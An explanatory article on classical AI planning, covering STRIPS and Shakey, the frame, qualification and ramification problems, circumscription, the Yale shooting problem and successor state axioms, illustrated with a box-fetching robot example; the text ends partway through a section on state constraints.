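# Why classical planners and symbolic AI systems fail when their assumptions are wrong

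## What a classical planner takes for granted

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a goal and descriptions of the current situation and the available actions, and returns actions that achieve the goal. Classical planners dominated research for most of the field's history. A classical planner returns a sequence of actions, and it assumes that the initial state is known, that its model of the world is complete and correct, and that only its own actions change anything.

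Classical planners belong to a wider family of programs that reason by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. The philosopher John Haugeland named this approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. A GOFAI program holds its knowledge as written statements, such as "there is a box in room 2" and "door 1 joins room 1 to room 2", and derives its conclusions from them step by step. People can therefore inspect its reasoning line by line, but any error or omission in the statements carries over into the conclusions.

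### Shakey and STRIPS

The standard example comes from Shakey, a mobile robot that a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes it as a wheeled cart no bigger than a small refrigerator. It carried a television camera, an optical rangefinder and feelers that registered contact. The group called it Shakey because the camera shook whenever the cart moved. The robot rolled through a few rooms and pushed large boxes from place to place.

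The robot's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in *STRIPS* (1971). *Research and Applications*, the final report to NASA for 1970–71 by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes it as one of five levels in a larger system. The bottom level is the vehicle and its radio link to the computer, and the second is low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT. The third level holds prewritten routines for larger actions, such as going somewhere or pushing an object, and these routines do some error correction of their own. STRIPS, the fourth level, combines the routines into plans, and PLANEX, an executive program at the top level, runs and supervises the plans.

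STRIPS worked on a model and did not control the robot's motors directly. For the planned experiments of 1971, the model consisted of 170 logical formulas about rooms, doors, walls, boxes and the robot's position and heading.

### States, operators, goals and plans

Nau's lecture slides for a current textbook, *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), define a classical planning domain as a triple Σ = (S, A, γ). S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The function γ maps a state s and an action a to the one state γ(s, a) that results from doing a in s. If a is impossible in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and it solves the problem if γ is defined at every step and the last state is a goal state. Nau calls γ a prediction function, which is apt because γ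 is part of the program and its output is only a forecast of what the world will do.

Nobody can write γ out as a table for a problem of any size. Even very simple problems, as Nau and Ghallab, in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems*, point out, can have many orders of magnitude more states than the universe has particles. STRIPS gets round this by describing a state as a set of statements and an action as an operator, which has three parts. The precondition says what must be true before the action, the delete list names statements that the action makes false or doubtful, and the add list names statements that it makes true. The update rule is then:

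> If Pre(a) holds in s, then γ(s, a) = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

The new state is the old state minus the delete list plus the add list. The planner may use the operator only where the precondition holds. Any statement on neither list stays the same. Fikes and Nilsson later called this the STRIPS assumption. It was their practical answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything an action does not change.

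The 1971 paper distinguishes an operator from its action routine. The routine is a program that makes the robot do something. The operator is the planner's description of what the routine does, and planning involves only operators. In one of the paper's test problems, STRIPS found a plan for turning on a light switch high on a wall, in which the robot pushes a box to the switch, climbs on it and turns on the light. The plan was correct by the rules of the model, but according to a footnote, the real robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches.

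The laboratory's operator for pushing an object across a room has a subtler gap. Its add list puts the object at the target coordinates. The model of Raphael and colleagues also holds a probable error for each object's position, but neither of the operator's lists includes that figure. The planner therefore treats a box's position as equally precise before and after a long push. Classical plans fail because of mismatches like this between what the model contains and what the routines and the world do.

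### Fetching a box from the next room

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain STRIPS with a small task. There are three rooms, R1, R2 and R3. Door D1 joins R1 and R2, and door D2 joins R2 and R3. The robot is in R1, a box is in R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. The initial model, M0, contains six statements:

```
INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
INROOM(BOX1, R2)
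BOX(BOX1)
CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)
for all x, y, z: if CONNECTS(x, y, z) then CONNECTS(x, z, y)

Goal: for some x, BOX(x) and INROOM(x, R1)
```

The sixth statement says that doors work in both directions. Two operators are available, and the sign $ in their delete lists stands for any value:

```
GOTHRU(door, from, to)
  precondition:  INROOM(ROBOT, from) and CONNECTS(door, from, to)
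  delete:        INROOM(ROBOT, $)
  add:           INROOM(ROBOT, to)

PUSHTHRU(box, door, from, to)
  precondition:  INROOM(box, from) and INROOM(ROBOT, from)
                 and CONNECTS(door, from, to)
  delete:        INROOM(ROBOT, $), INROOM(box, $)
  add:           INROOM(ROBOT, to), INROOM(box, to)
```

STRIPS works backwards from the goal, using a theorem prover to test what follows from a model. It first fails to prove the goal from M0, because the only box is in R2. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds PUSHTHRU with BOX1 as the box and R1 as the destination. The operator's precondition becomes a new subgoal, which requires the box and the robot to be in the same room, with a door leading from that room to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 leads from R2 to R1, so the only unmet condition is that the robot must be in R2.

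GOTHRU can move the robot into R2, and its precondition already holds in M0, so STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to M0. This deletes INROOM(ROBOT, R1), adds INROOM(ROBOT, R2) and produces the model M1, in which the push is possible. PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) then deletes the current locations of the robot and the box, adds R1 as the location of each, and produces M2, from which the goal follows.

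| | M0 | M1, after GOTHRU | M2, after PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's room | R1 | R2 | R1 |
| Box's room | R2 | R2 | R1 |
| BOX1 is a box; doors and what they connect | as given | unchanged | unchanged |

All this happens before the robot moves. M1 and M2 are hypothetical worlds, and Fikes and colleagues write only that executing the actions in the real one would "presumably" accomplish the task. Nothing in the example specifies whether D1 is open or whether the robot can move the box. The operators in Shakey's laboratory model were stricter. The robot could go through a door only if it was next to the door and the doorway was clear on both sides, and it could push only objects that the model marked as pushable.

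### The assumptions and what each one buys

The same 1972 paper lists what the planning model leaves out. An operation may not have its intended effect, the sensors may give inaccurate data, and mechanical tolerances may introduce errors as the plan runs. The robot can simply perform the operators in order only in what the paper calls an "ideal" world. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson add three simplifications that STRIPS made about the world itself: only one action can occur at a time, nothing changes except through the planned actions, and actions are effectively instantaneous.

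Spelled out for the box-fetching robot, the assumptions of a classical planner are these:

| Assumption | In the example | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Robot and box can stand in nine arrangements | Search can in principle cover every state and settle whether a plan exists |
| Full observability | The planner knows that the box is in R2 | Planning starts from one state instead of many candidates |
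| Determinism | A push through D1 always ends with the box in R1 | Each action has one outcome, so the plan needs no branches |
| No exogenous events (changes that the agent did not cause) | Nobody else moves the box or shuts the door | The planner has only its own actions to predict |
| A complete and correct model | The operators mention everything that matters to going and pushing | A proof about the model is also a proof about the world |
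| A fixed goal to be reached | A box in R1, by any route | The last state alone decides whether a plan is good |
| No durations | Crossing a room takes no time | Only the order of actions matters, with no deadlines or overlaps |
| Planning finished before acting | The robot waits while STRIPS searches | The planner can take as long as it likes |

Seven of these assumptions are in Nau and Ghallab's 2004 list. Their remaining item is that the plan is a single unbranching sequence. They do not list the correctness of the model, although the rest of the theory relies on the planner receiving an accurate description of the system.

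The assumptions depend on one another. Nau and Ghallab observe that a classical planner needs complete knowledge only of the initial state, because determinism lets it predict all the others. The program that carries out the plan can therefore be an open-loop controller, one that gets no feedback while it works. The robot could fetch the box without looking. But if the push sometimes fails, the robot can no longer work out where the box is afterward from where everything was at the start. It has to look again, and the plan has no step for that.

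The last row of the table, which assumes that the world doesn't change during planning, was a strong assumption in 1971. STRIPS took between 66 and 123 seconds of computer time on its three test problems, whose solutions had four to six steps. Someone could have moved a box in that time, and the finished plan would still have been based on the room as it was when planning began.

### The closed-world assumption

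Many planners also make the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement not listed as true in a state description is false. Nau's definition of when an action is applicable includes this assumption, so a precondition such as "door D1 is not blocked" holds if the description does not contain "door D1 is blocked".

The convention keeps descriptions short. INROOM(BOX1, R2) is enough, without further statements that the box is not in R1 or R3. But the convention does not distinguish between a statement that somebody checked and found false and one that nobody checked. On a closed-world reading of M0, room R3 is empty, although nothing in the example suggests that anyone has looked.

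STRIPS used ordinary logic, in which a statement missing from the model is unproven, not false, so Shakey's laboratory model listed the unblocked sides of the doorways one by one. But the system made something very like a closed-world assumption about the contents of rooms. A label on each room recorded whether its contents were known, and the system assumed that no new object would ever appear in a known room. Only one room, the "mystery room", had unknown contents. The system used the labels to decide when to take pictures, so if somebody had left a chair in a known room, the chair would have been missing from the model and the robot would have had no reason to look for it.

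### A conditional guarantee

If these assumptions hold, a classical planner's plan is certain to reach the goal. Suppose the world starts in the state that s₀ describes, each action routine produces exactly the change that γ predicts when run where its operator's precondition holds, and nothing else intervenes. Then the first action puts the world in state s₁, the second in s₂, and so on up to sₙ, which is a goal state.

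If the model is wrong, the plan may still work, but the planner can no longer guarantee it. If R2 contained a second box, the robot would still fetch BOX1. If BOX1 were already in R1, the goal would hold from the start and the robot would go to R2 unnecessarily. If BOX1 were in R3, the robot would push against nothing and return without a box. The planner cannot tell these cases apart because it predicts M2 in all three. Similarly, a finding that no plan exists applies only to the model. The real robot may be able to reach the goal in a way that no operator describes.

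Nau says that most real environments violate the assumptions and so cause prediction errors, but he considers this acceptable where the errors are infrequent and their consequences mild. The people who deploy the planner have to judge whether that is the case, because the planner's model contains nothing about its own error rate.

In some domains the assumptions hold almost by definition. Fikes and Nilsson recall that before Shakey most research on problem solving dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that an action has the effects specified in its model. In a sliding-tile puzzle or a formal proof, the rules define the domain, so there is no outside world that they could describe wrongly. Chess fits only partly, because each move has an exact result but the opponent also moves. Engineers can bring other domains closer to this ideal. Nau and Ghallab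 give the example of a machine tool cutting metal, where the outcome varies at random but planners can usually treat it as deterministic by allowing for machining tolerances.

When the model is good, a classical planner can save a lot of programming. Sardiña's 2025 course, *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, compares a problem description of some tens of lines with a hand-written solution of thousands of lines of C++. The same planner can also be used for any other problem that somebody can describe in its language. But somebody has to write that description, and the search is at least NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

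Nau and Ghallab wrote that the restrictions of classical planning exclude most problems of practical interest. The successes they cite, such as the control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft and programs that play bridge, came from systems each built for a single application. Competition results were also a poor guide to practical usefulness. IxTeT, a planner that did badly in the 2002 international planning competition, was being used successfully for robot motion planning, a task that most of its competitors could not have represented.

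## The frame problem in logic and the STRIPS answer to it

The SRI laboratory adopted the STRIPS assumption, that statements not listed in an action's effects stay as they were, only after trying to do without it. Shakey's first planner worked entirely in logic and had to prove, for each action, everything that the action did not change.

### Planning as theorem proving

Formal logic is not well suited to describing change. Brachman and Levesque (2003) note in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that critics sometimes call first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not") overly "static", because its sentences are either true or false in an interpretation and stay that way. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed the situation calculus as a way around this. A situation is the state of the world at one instant, and every statement whose truth can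 change takes a situation as an extra argument. For example, INROOM(BOX1, R2) becomes INROOM(BOX1, R2, S0), where S0 is the initial situation. In current notation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A statement about the future is then an ordinary sentence that mentions a later situation.

Cordell Green, a member of the Shakey group, turned this into a planner. Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993), in *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence*, credit him with the first implementation of deductive reasoning about plans. In Green's style, the box-fetching task looks like this, with lower-case letters standing for any value:

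```
1. INROOM(ROBOT, R1, S0)
2. INROOM(BOX1, R2, S0)
3. if INROOM(ROBOT, x, s) and CONNECTS(d, x, y)
   then INROOM(ROBOT, y, do(GOTHRU(d, x, y), s))
4. if INROOM(ROBOT, x, s) and INROOM(b, x, s) and CONNECTS(d, x, y)
   then INROOM(ROBOT, y, do(PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, y), s))
    and INROOM(b, y, do(PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, y), s))
5. Nothing is in two different rooms in the same situation.
```

The statements about what the doors connect carry over from the earlier example. They have no situation argument because no action in the example changes those connections. Raphael and colleagues took the same shortcut in the laboratory's 1970 report, leaving the situation out of "B1 is a box" because they considered no action, such as sawing or burning, that would stop B1 from being a box.

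To get a plan, the user asks the theorem prover to show that some situation s exists in which INROOM(BOX1, R1, s) is true. If the prover finds a constructive proof, the proof names the situation:

> s = do(PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1), do(GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), S0))

Reading this from the inside out gives the plan. The approach was attractive because the prover's ordinary bookkeeping produced the plan, so the laboratory needed no special planning program.

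### Where is the box after the robot moves?

With these five axioms, however, the prover never finds that proof. Let S1 be the situation after the robot has gone through D1. By axiom 3, the robot is in R2 in S1. To apply axiom 4 to the push, the prover must also show that the box is in R2 in S1, but axiom 2 gives the box's location only in S0.

More searching would not produce a proof that BOX1 is in R2. All five axioms are also true in a world where BOX1 jumps to R3 whenever the robot passes through D1, and a valid proof cannot lead from true statements to a false one. Raphael and colleagues describe the same result in an example with a box at position B. Once the robot moves from A to C, the system can no longer derive the box's location.

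The obvious remedy is to add an axiom stating that the box stays put:

```
if INROOM(b, r, s) and b is not ROBOT
then INROOM(b, r, do(GOTHRU(d, x, y), s))
```

This is a frame axiom, a statement of something that an action does not change. With it the prover can carry the box's location over from S0 to S1, apply axiom 4 and finish the proof. But the axiom covers only which rooms boxes are in. If the robot's model also records whether door D2 is open, which lights are on and what color the box is, each of these needs a frame axiom for GOTHRU, another for PUSHTHRU, and so on for every other action. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

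According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties generally require almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. If there are 20 actions and 100 facts, and each action changes 3 facts, then the action changes the fact in only 60 of the 2,000 action-fact pairs. The other 1,940 pairs each need a frame axiom, and a twenty-first action of the same kind would add 97 more. Variables help a little, since the axiom above covers every box and room at once, but frame axioms can outnumber effect axioms even in toy problems. Lee and colleagues describe a four-block world in which stacking one block on another has one axiom for its effects and three for its non-effects.

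The axioms take work to use as well as to write. If a plan has ten steps and the last one depends on a fact from the beginning, the prover must carry that fact through nine intermediate situations, with a separate inference each time. Lee and colleagues observe that, as a result, most steps of a proof only check that things have not changed. The SRI report of 1970 described Green's method as elegant but extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations, and attributed this mainly to the frame problem.

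Storing a complete description of every situation would avoid the proofs but could take too much memory. Raphael and colleagues consider a modest case with 1,000 facts, six plausible actions in any situation and a task that takes four actions. The search must then keep track of about 1,000 hypothetical situations, which requires storing a million facts. The laboratory's new computer had a main memory of less than 200,000 words. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000 entries, but the program then needs a way to work out which original facts still hold at any point. They therefore treat the frame problem as a search for a practical method, and compare it to the traveling salesman problem, for which a correct procedure is easy to state but usually worthless.

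### Taking the update out of the logic

STRIPS was the laboratory's practical method. In a note from October 1970, included in the same report, Nilsson and Fikes find two faults in Green's planner. First, it mixes the search through possible sequences of actions with the search for proofs about a single situation. Second, and more seriously in their view, somebody has to state, and the prover has to use, an axiom for each relation that an action leaves unchanged.

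To solve this, they removed the application of operators from the deductive system. The planner still uses a theorem prover to answer questions within one state, but a separate procedure applies the delete and add lists without logical inference. When the robot goes through D1, the planner copies INROOM(BOX1, R2) into the new state without proving that the box has stayed where it was. In the example with 20 actions, 60 listed changes replace 1,940 frame axioms.

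Richard Waldinger, also at SRI, proposed an alternative that kept the update inside the logic by collecting all the facts about a situation into one object. A single axiom for GOTHRU could then replace the robot's location and use one variable to carry over "all the rest" unchanged. Raphael and colleagues doubted that this was practical, because a theorem prover would have to match patterns over whole sets of facts, and its strategies might be grossly inefficient for that task.

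Both schemes replace the frame axioms with a strong assumption that the modeler has listed everything each action changes. When a frame axiom is missing from Green's formulation, the prover cannot show that the box is still in R2, and it fails to find a plan that would have worked. When a STRIPS operator is missing an effect, the planner instead keeps a false statement and uses it to plan later steps.

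Suppose that door D1 has a spring and swings shut behind the robot. Green's system could infer that the door would be open for the return trip only if somebody had written "going through a door leaves it open", a false statement that a colleague could read and object to. In STRIPS nobody has to write that statement, because the planner assumes the door stays open unless GOTHRU's listed effects include closing it.

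The laboratory had seen a version of this difficulty before STRIPS. In a paper of June 1970, printed in the same report, Raphael calls it insufficient to specify which facts each action changes. In his example, box B2 stands on box B1, and the model contains the derived fact that B2 is at position B. If an operator for pushing B1 away lists only B1's new position, the derived fact stays in the model although it is now false. STRIPS handled derived facts by relating them to a small set of primitive relations, such as an object's position. If "B1 is next to B2" is derived from the positions of the two boxes, it must be deleted when either position is deleted. The update procedure also deletes any compound statement that contains a deleted fact. This sometimes removes statements that are still true, which is acceptable, according to the note, because it keeps a consistent model consistent.

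### When a STRIPS operator is sound

For years nobody could say precisely when this procedure gives correct answers. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson call their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credit Vladimir Lifschitz with providing a satisfactory semantics in 1987. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* presents his analysis in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can check, setting out his definitions step by step.

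Lifschitz compares the operator with the real action, which he treats as a function f from states of the world to states of the world. An operator with precondition Pre, add list Add and delete list Del is sound for f if, in every state s where Pre holds:

- f is possible in s and leads to a state s′;
- each simple fact that is true in s and not in Del is still true in s′;
- each simple fact that is false in s and not in Add is still false in s′;
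- everything in Add is true in s′;
- everything in Del but not in Add is false in s′.

A simple fact is a single statement, such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), without "or", "not" or "if". The condition on false facts is needed because, under the closed-world assumption, the planner would treat an unlisted new fact as false.

The soundness theorem then covers whole plans. Suppose that every operator is sound, and that the initial model consists of simple facts and is true of the real initial state under the closed-world assumption. Then the agent can really perform the actions of any plan the planner accepts, in order, and every statement in the final model is true of the final state. The proof is by induction on the length of the plan.

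We therefore have to justify the STRIPS assumption for each operator. To trust PUSHTHRU, we must establish that a push changes nothing except the rooms of the robot and the box in every state where its precondition holds. A single exception makes the operator unsound, even if that exception never arises in a plan. Soundness also depends on the model's vocabulary. PUSHTHRU may be sound as long as the model describes only which room each thing is in. If somebody then adds the true statement that BOX1 is next to BOX2 as a separate basic fact, the operator becomes unsound, although neither it nor the robot has changed. A push into R1 separates the boxes, but PUSHTHRU does not delete the statement.

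*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* also proves that any well-formed plan in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, meets the soundness conditions. The proof defines f as the update that the operator prescribes, so the operator matches f by construction. That is enough for a puzzle, but for a robot f is whatever happens in the room, and no proof about the description can establish that the operator matches it.

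### Persistence as a default

Other researchers hoped to keep the update inside logic and replace the frame axioms with a single rule that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule the common sense law of inertia.

Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is monotonic: new axioms never invalidate old conclusions. The law of inertia needs conclusions that a reasoner can take back. Moving an object does not normally change its color, so a reasoner should conclude that a moved object keeps its color. If it then learns that somebody moved the object into a pot of paint, it should drop that conclusion. A classical reasoner would keep both the old conclusion and the new one, which contradict each other. Lee and colleagues list several logics from around 1980 that give up monotonicity, including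 Reiter's default logic, whose rules allow a conclusion as long as it is consistent with what is known.

McCarthy's own proposal was circumscription. Applied to the frame problem, it uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and one general axiom:

```
if fact f holds in s, and not Ab(f, a, s), then f holds in do(a, s)
```

The effect axioms specify the exceptions. GOTHRU, for instance, is abnormal with respect to the room that the robot leaves. The axioms still allow everything to be abnormal, so circumscription adds a preference for as little abnormality as possible. In logic, a model is any complete account of events in which all the axioms are true. A model is minimal if no other model has a strictly smaller set of abnormalities, and under circumscription a conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

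This works for the robot's first step. In every model, moving from R1 to R2 is abnormal with respect to the robot's old room. A model in which the box also jumps to R3 has an extra abnormality that nothing requires, so it is not minimal. The box therefore stays in R2 in the minimal models of that step, and one general axiom has replaced all the frame axioms.

### The Yale shooting problem

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, showed that the preference fails over several steps. In their example, a person is alive at the start, and somebody loads a gun, waits and shoots. Under the first of two effect axioms, loading makes the gun loaded. Under the second, shooting a loaded gun is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive, and the person is dead afterward. The general axiom covers everything else.

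The expected conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that the person dies. But the axioms have two kinds of minimal model:

| | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot), at the shot | Ab(loaded, wait), during the wait |

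In the unwanted story, the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait. This adds one abnormality but avoids another, because shooting an unloaded gun kills nobody. Neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both stories are minimal. Since a conclusion has to be true in all minimal models, the reasoner can conclude only that the person is dead or the gun was not loaded.

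Fetching the box has the same structure. In the expected story, the robot changes rooms, and then the push moves both the robot and the box, which makes three abnormalities. In the unwanted story, the box moves out of R2 while the robot is on its way. The push then lacks its precondition and changes nothing, so the only abnormalities are the robot's move and the box's. Neither set contains the other, so the reasoner cannot show that the plan works. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing the sets would be worse, because the reasoner would prefer the unwanted story, which has two abnormalities rather than three.

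One early repair was to prefer stories in which changes happen as late as possible. This picks the expected story in both examples, but it goes wrong when the reasoner has to explain something that has already happened. Suppose the robot leaves a box in R2, spends an hour elsewhere and returns to find the box gone. A reasoner using this rule concludes that the box disappeared at the last possible moment, although the evidence doesn't favor that moment over any other.

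Minimizing abnormality gives the wrong result here because it allows a change without a cause to replace a change with one. People reject the unwanted story because they know that waiting does not unload a gun.

### Successor state axioms

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 writes that knowledge about causes directly into the axioms, and it needs only classical logic. For each fact F that can change, the author of the model writes one successor state axiom:

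> F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula γ⁺(a, s) describes all the ways action a can make F true in situation s, and γ⁻(a, s) describes all the ways it can make F false. The axiom means that F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The axiom applies to actions whose preconditions hold.

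For the location of a box b, the derivation starts from the effects. The only action that brings b into room r is a push through some door d from some other room x, and the only action that takes b out of r is a push from r to some other room y:

```
γ⁺:  for some d and x,  a = PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, r)
γ⁻:  for some d and y,  a = PUSHTHRU(b, d, r, y)
```

The usual effect axioms provide one direction: if γ⁺ holds, b is in r afterward, and if γ⁻ holds, it is not. Reiter then adds the assumption that these are the only causes. If b was not in r before the action and is in r after it, then γ⁺ must have held. If b was in r and no longer is, then γ⁻ must have held. Now suppose that b was in r and γ⁻ does not hold. If b were no longer in r, the assumption would require γ⁻, which is a contradiction, so b has stayed. Suppose instead that b is in r after the action. Either it was not there before, in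 which case γ⁺ held, or it was there already and γ⁻ did not hold, because otherwise it would have left. Together these cases give the successor state axiom:

```
INROOM(b, r, do(a, s))  if and only if
     for some d and x,  a = PUSHTHRU(b, d, x, r)
  or ( INROOM(b, r, s)  and  for no d and y,  a = PUSHTHRU(b, d, r, y) )
```

We can now answer the question that Green's axioms left open. With BOX1 for b, R2 for r and GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) for a, neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ holds, because going through a door is not a push. The axiom therefore reduces to "BOX1 is in R2 in S1 if and only if it was in R2 in S0". The box was in R2 in S0, so it is still there in S1. For the next action, PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1), γ⁺ holds for R1 and γ⁻ holds for R2, so the box is in R1 and no longer in R2. The same method rules out the unwanted Yale story. If waiting is not among the actions that unload a gun, a gun that was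 loaded before the wait is still loaded after it.

The prover must also show that the robot can carry out the sequence. Brachman and Levesque (2005) call this question legality and distinguish it from projection, the question of what would hold after the sequence. To establish legality, the prover shows that each action's precondition holds in the situation that the earlier actions produce. The push is possible only if the box is still in R2 when the robot arrives, so this check also depends on a solution to the frame problem.

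For the example with 20 actions and 100 facts, the saving is large:

| What the author has to write | Explicit frame axioms | Successor state axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | 60 | Inside the 100 axioms below |
| Non-effects | 1,940 | None |
| One axiom per fact | None | 100 |
| Statements that two actions are different | None | 190 |
| Total | 2,000 | 290 |

Both methods also need 20 axioms for the preconditions. The 190 statements, one for each pair of the 20 actions, let the prover conclude, for example, that going through a door and pushing are different actions. A program can generate these statements because they follow a fixed pattern, so the main work left to do by hand is writing the 100 axioms, which together mention the same 60 effects as before.

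The STRIPS add and delete lists contain the same 60 effects, but STRIPS groups them by action and Reiter groups them by fact. Adding an action in STRIPS therefore requires one new operator. In Reiter's scheme, the modeler has to rewrite the axiom of every fact that the new action changes, because the old axiom rules out any cause it does not list. Circumscription is easier to extend than Reiter's scheme, since a new exception requires adding only one formula.

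### What it means that the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", citing a 1997 book by Murray Shanahan and a 2015 work by Lifschitz. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and according to the encyclopedia, several formalisms now do this well enough for research in logic-based AI. Modelers can derive the right conclusions about what persists without writing out the non-effects of actions. Philosophers also use the term "frame problem" for the separate, wider question of how an agent finds what matters to a decision.

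The verdict concerns a way of writing knowledge down, and it presupposes that the author has that knowledge. In Reiter's derivation, this presupposition is the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every cause. Nothing in logic supports that assumption, which is a claim about boxes, doors and robots that somebody has to make from experience.

Suppose a colleague carries BOX1 into R3 while the robot is passing through D1. The successor state axiom still leads to a valid proof that the box is in R2, because the robot's action was not a push. The author can add an action for colleagues who carry boxes, and the axiom will then give the right answer for any sequence that includes it. But the planner builds its sequences in advance from the robot's own actions. To include the colleague's action, it would need advance information that the colleague was coming.

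## Missing preconditions and side effects

A plan can fail even if no one interferes, because an operator may misdescribe the robot's own actions. If the operator lacks a precondition, the planner may use the action where it cannot work. If it lacks an effect, the planner may still treat a statement as true after the action has made it false. Either fault violates Lifschitz's soundness conditions, and the planner cannot detect it during the search because the search uses only the operators.

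### Two faults in the box plan

Suppose door D1 is locked. GOTHRU's precondition doesn't mention locks, so STRIPS finds the same plan as before and predicts the same states, M1 and M2. In the building, the robot rolls up to D1 and stops. Without feedback, it then starts the push routine on the wrong side of the door.

Now suppose D1 is unlocked and a cup stands on the box. The initial model also contains ON(CUP1, BOX1) and INROOM(CUP1, R2). The robot pushes the box into R1 and the cup moves with it, but PUSHTHRU updates only the rooms of the robot and the box in the model.

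| | After GOTHRU: model | After GOTHRU: world | After PUSHTHRU: model | After PUSHTHRU: world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked: robot | R2 | **R1** | R1 | R1 |
| Door locked: box | R2 | R2 | R1 | **R2** |
| Cup on box: box | R2 | R2 | R1 | R1 |
| Cup on box: cup | R2 | R2 | R2 | **R1** |

When the door is locked, the model has the wrong location for the robot after the first step and for the box after the second. After the second step the robot's location is correct again, but only by accident, because the plan was to end in R1 and the robot never left. Someone who noticed only that the box was missing would probably blame the push, although the faulty operator is GOTHRU.

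The error about the cup's location can go unnoticed for much longer, because the plan reaches its goal. If the user next asks for a cup in R2, the planner returns an empty plan, because M2 already contains INROOM(CUP1, R2). The robot does nothing, and the task counts as done even though the cup is not in R2.

The obvious repairs are to add "the door is unlocked" to GOTHRU's precondition and the cup's room to PUSHTHRU's lists, but each repair leaves similar cases unfixed.

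### The qualification problem

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to work. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by McCarthy. His best-known illustration is a potato in the tailpipe of a car. A driver might list fuel, a charged battery and the right key as the conditions for starting the engine, but nobody would list the absence of a potato. A modeler who added that condition would still have missed other obstructions, such as a rag. Similarly, the robot's door may be locked, but it may also be jammed, wedged from the other side or too narrow for a robot with a new bumper.

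A longer list of preconditions also takes more work to use. In ordinary logic the planner must prove every precondition, so a robot with a very complete list for GOTHRU could not leave R1 until somebody had established that there was no wedge behind D1. The closed-world assumption removes this work by treating every obstacle that the model doesn't mention as absent. But then the precondition about the wedge helps only if the robot or a person has already found the wedge.

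Default logic can deal with all the obstacles in one rule, which applies as long as its assumption is consistent with what the reasoner knows:

```
prerequisite:  INROOM(ROBOT, x) and CONNECTS(d, x, y)
assumption:    nothing prevents passage through d
conclusion:    the robot can go through d to y
```

If the reasoner receives the fact that D1 is locked, and already has a rule that locks prevent passage, the assumption is no longer consistent with its information and the reasoner drops the conclusion. The author can add knowledge about wedges later without rewriting GOTHRU.

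The rule is a reasonable basis for acting, but it can't guarantee success because it checks only for consistency with what the reasoner knows. A door that nobody has tried passes that check whether or not it is locked. The rule also doesn't account for how often the assumption fails. It gives the same conclusion for a door that jams once in ten years and one that jams every other day, so the designer has to judge separately how likely a failure is and how serious it would be. Small risks add up over a long plan. If each of 20 actions independently has a 99 percent chance of meeting normal conditions, the chance that all of them do is about 82 percent.

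Lee and colleagues are less worried. They argue that people solve problems with local knowledge, and that ground engineers working out why an aircraft can't take off need not think about the weather or a blocked runway. But the engineers can ignore the runway because somebody else at the airport is responsible for it, so the robot can ignore the lock only if somebody is similarly responsible for the doors.

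### The ramification problem

The problem of representing an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem, a name that Lee and colleagues credit to Finger (1986). In their example, moving a desk across a study also moves the papers in its drawers and the desk's shadow, among many other trivial changes. A modeler can leave out the shadow but has to find some way to include the cup on the box.

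STRIPS partly addressed this problem by recording which primitive facts supported each derived fact. Suppose the cup's room is derived from ON(CUP1, BOX1) and INROOM(BOX1, R2). When the push deletes INROOM(BOX1, R2), STRIPS also deletes the cup's old room, and the theorem prover can then derive from the updated model that the cup is in R1. The description of PUSHTHRU does not have to mention cups. However, the room of a cup on the floor can't be derived from other facts, so it would have to be primitive. The modeler would need to treat a cup's room as derived in some states and primitive in others.

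A more general approach is to write state constraints, which are rules that hold in every state:

```
if ON(x, y) and INROOM(y, r) then INROOM(x, r)
```

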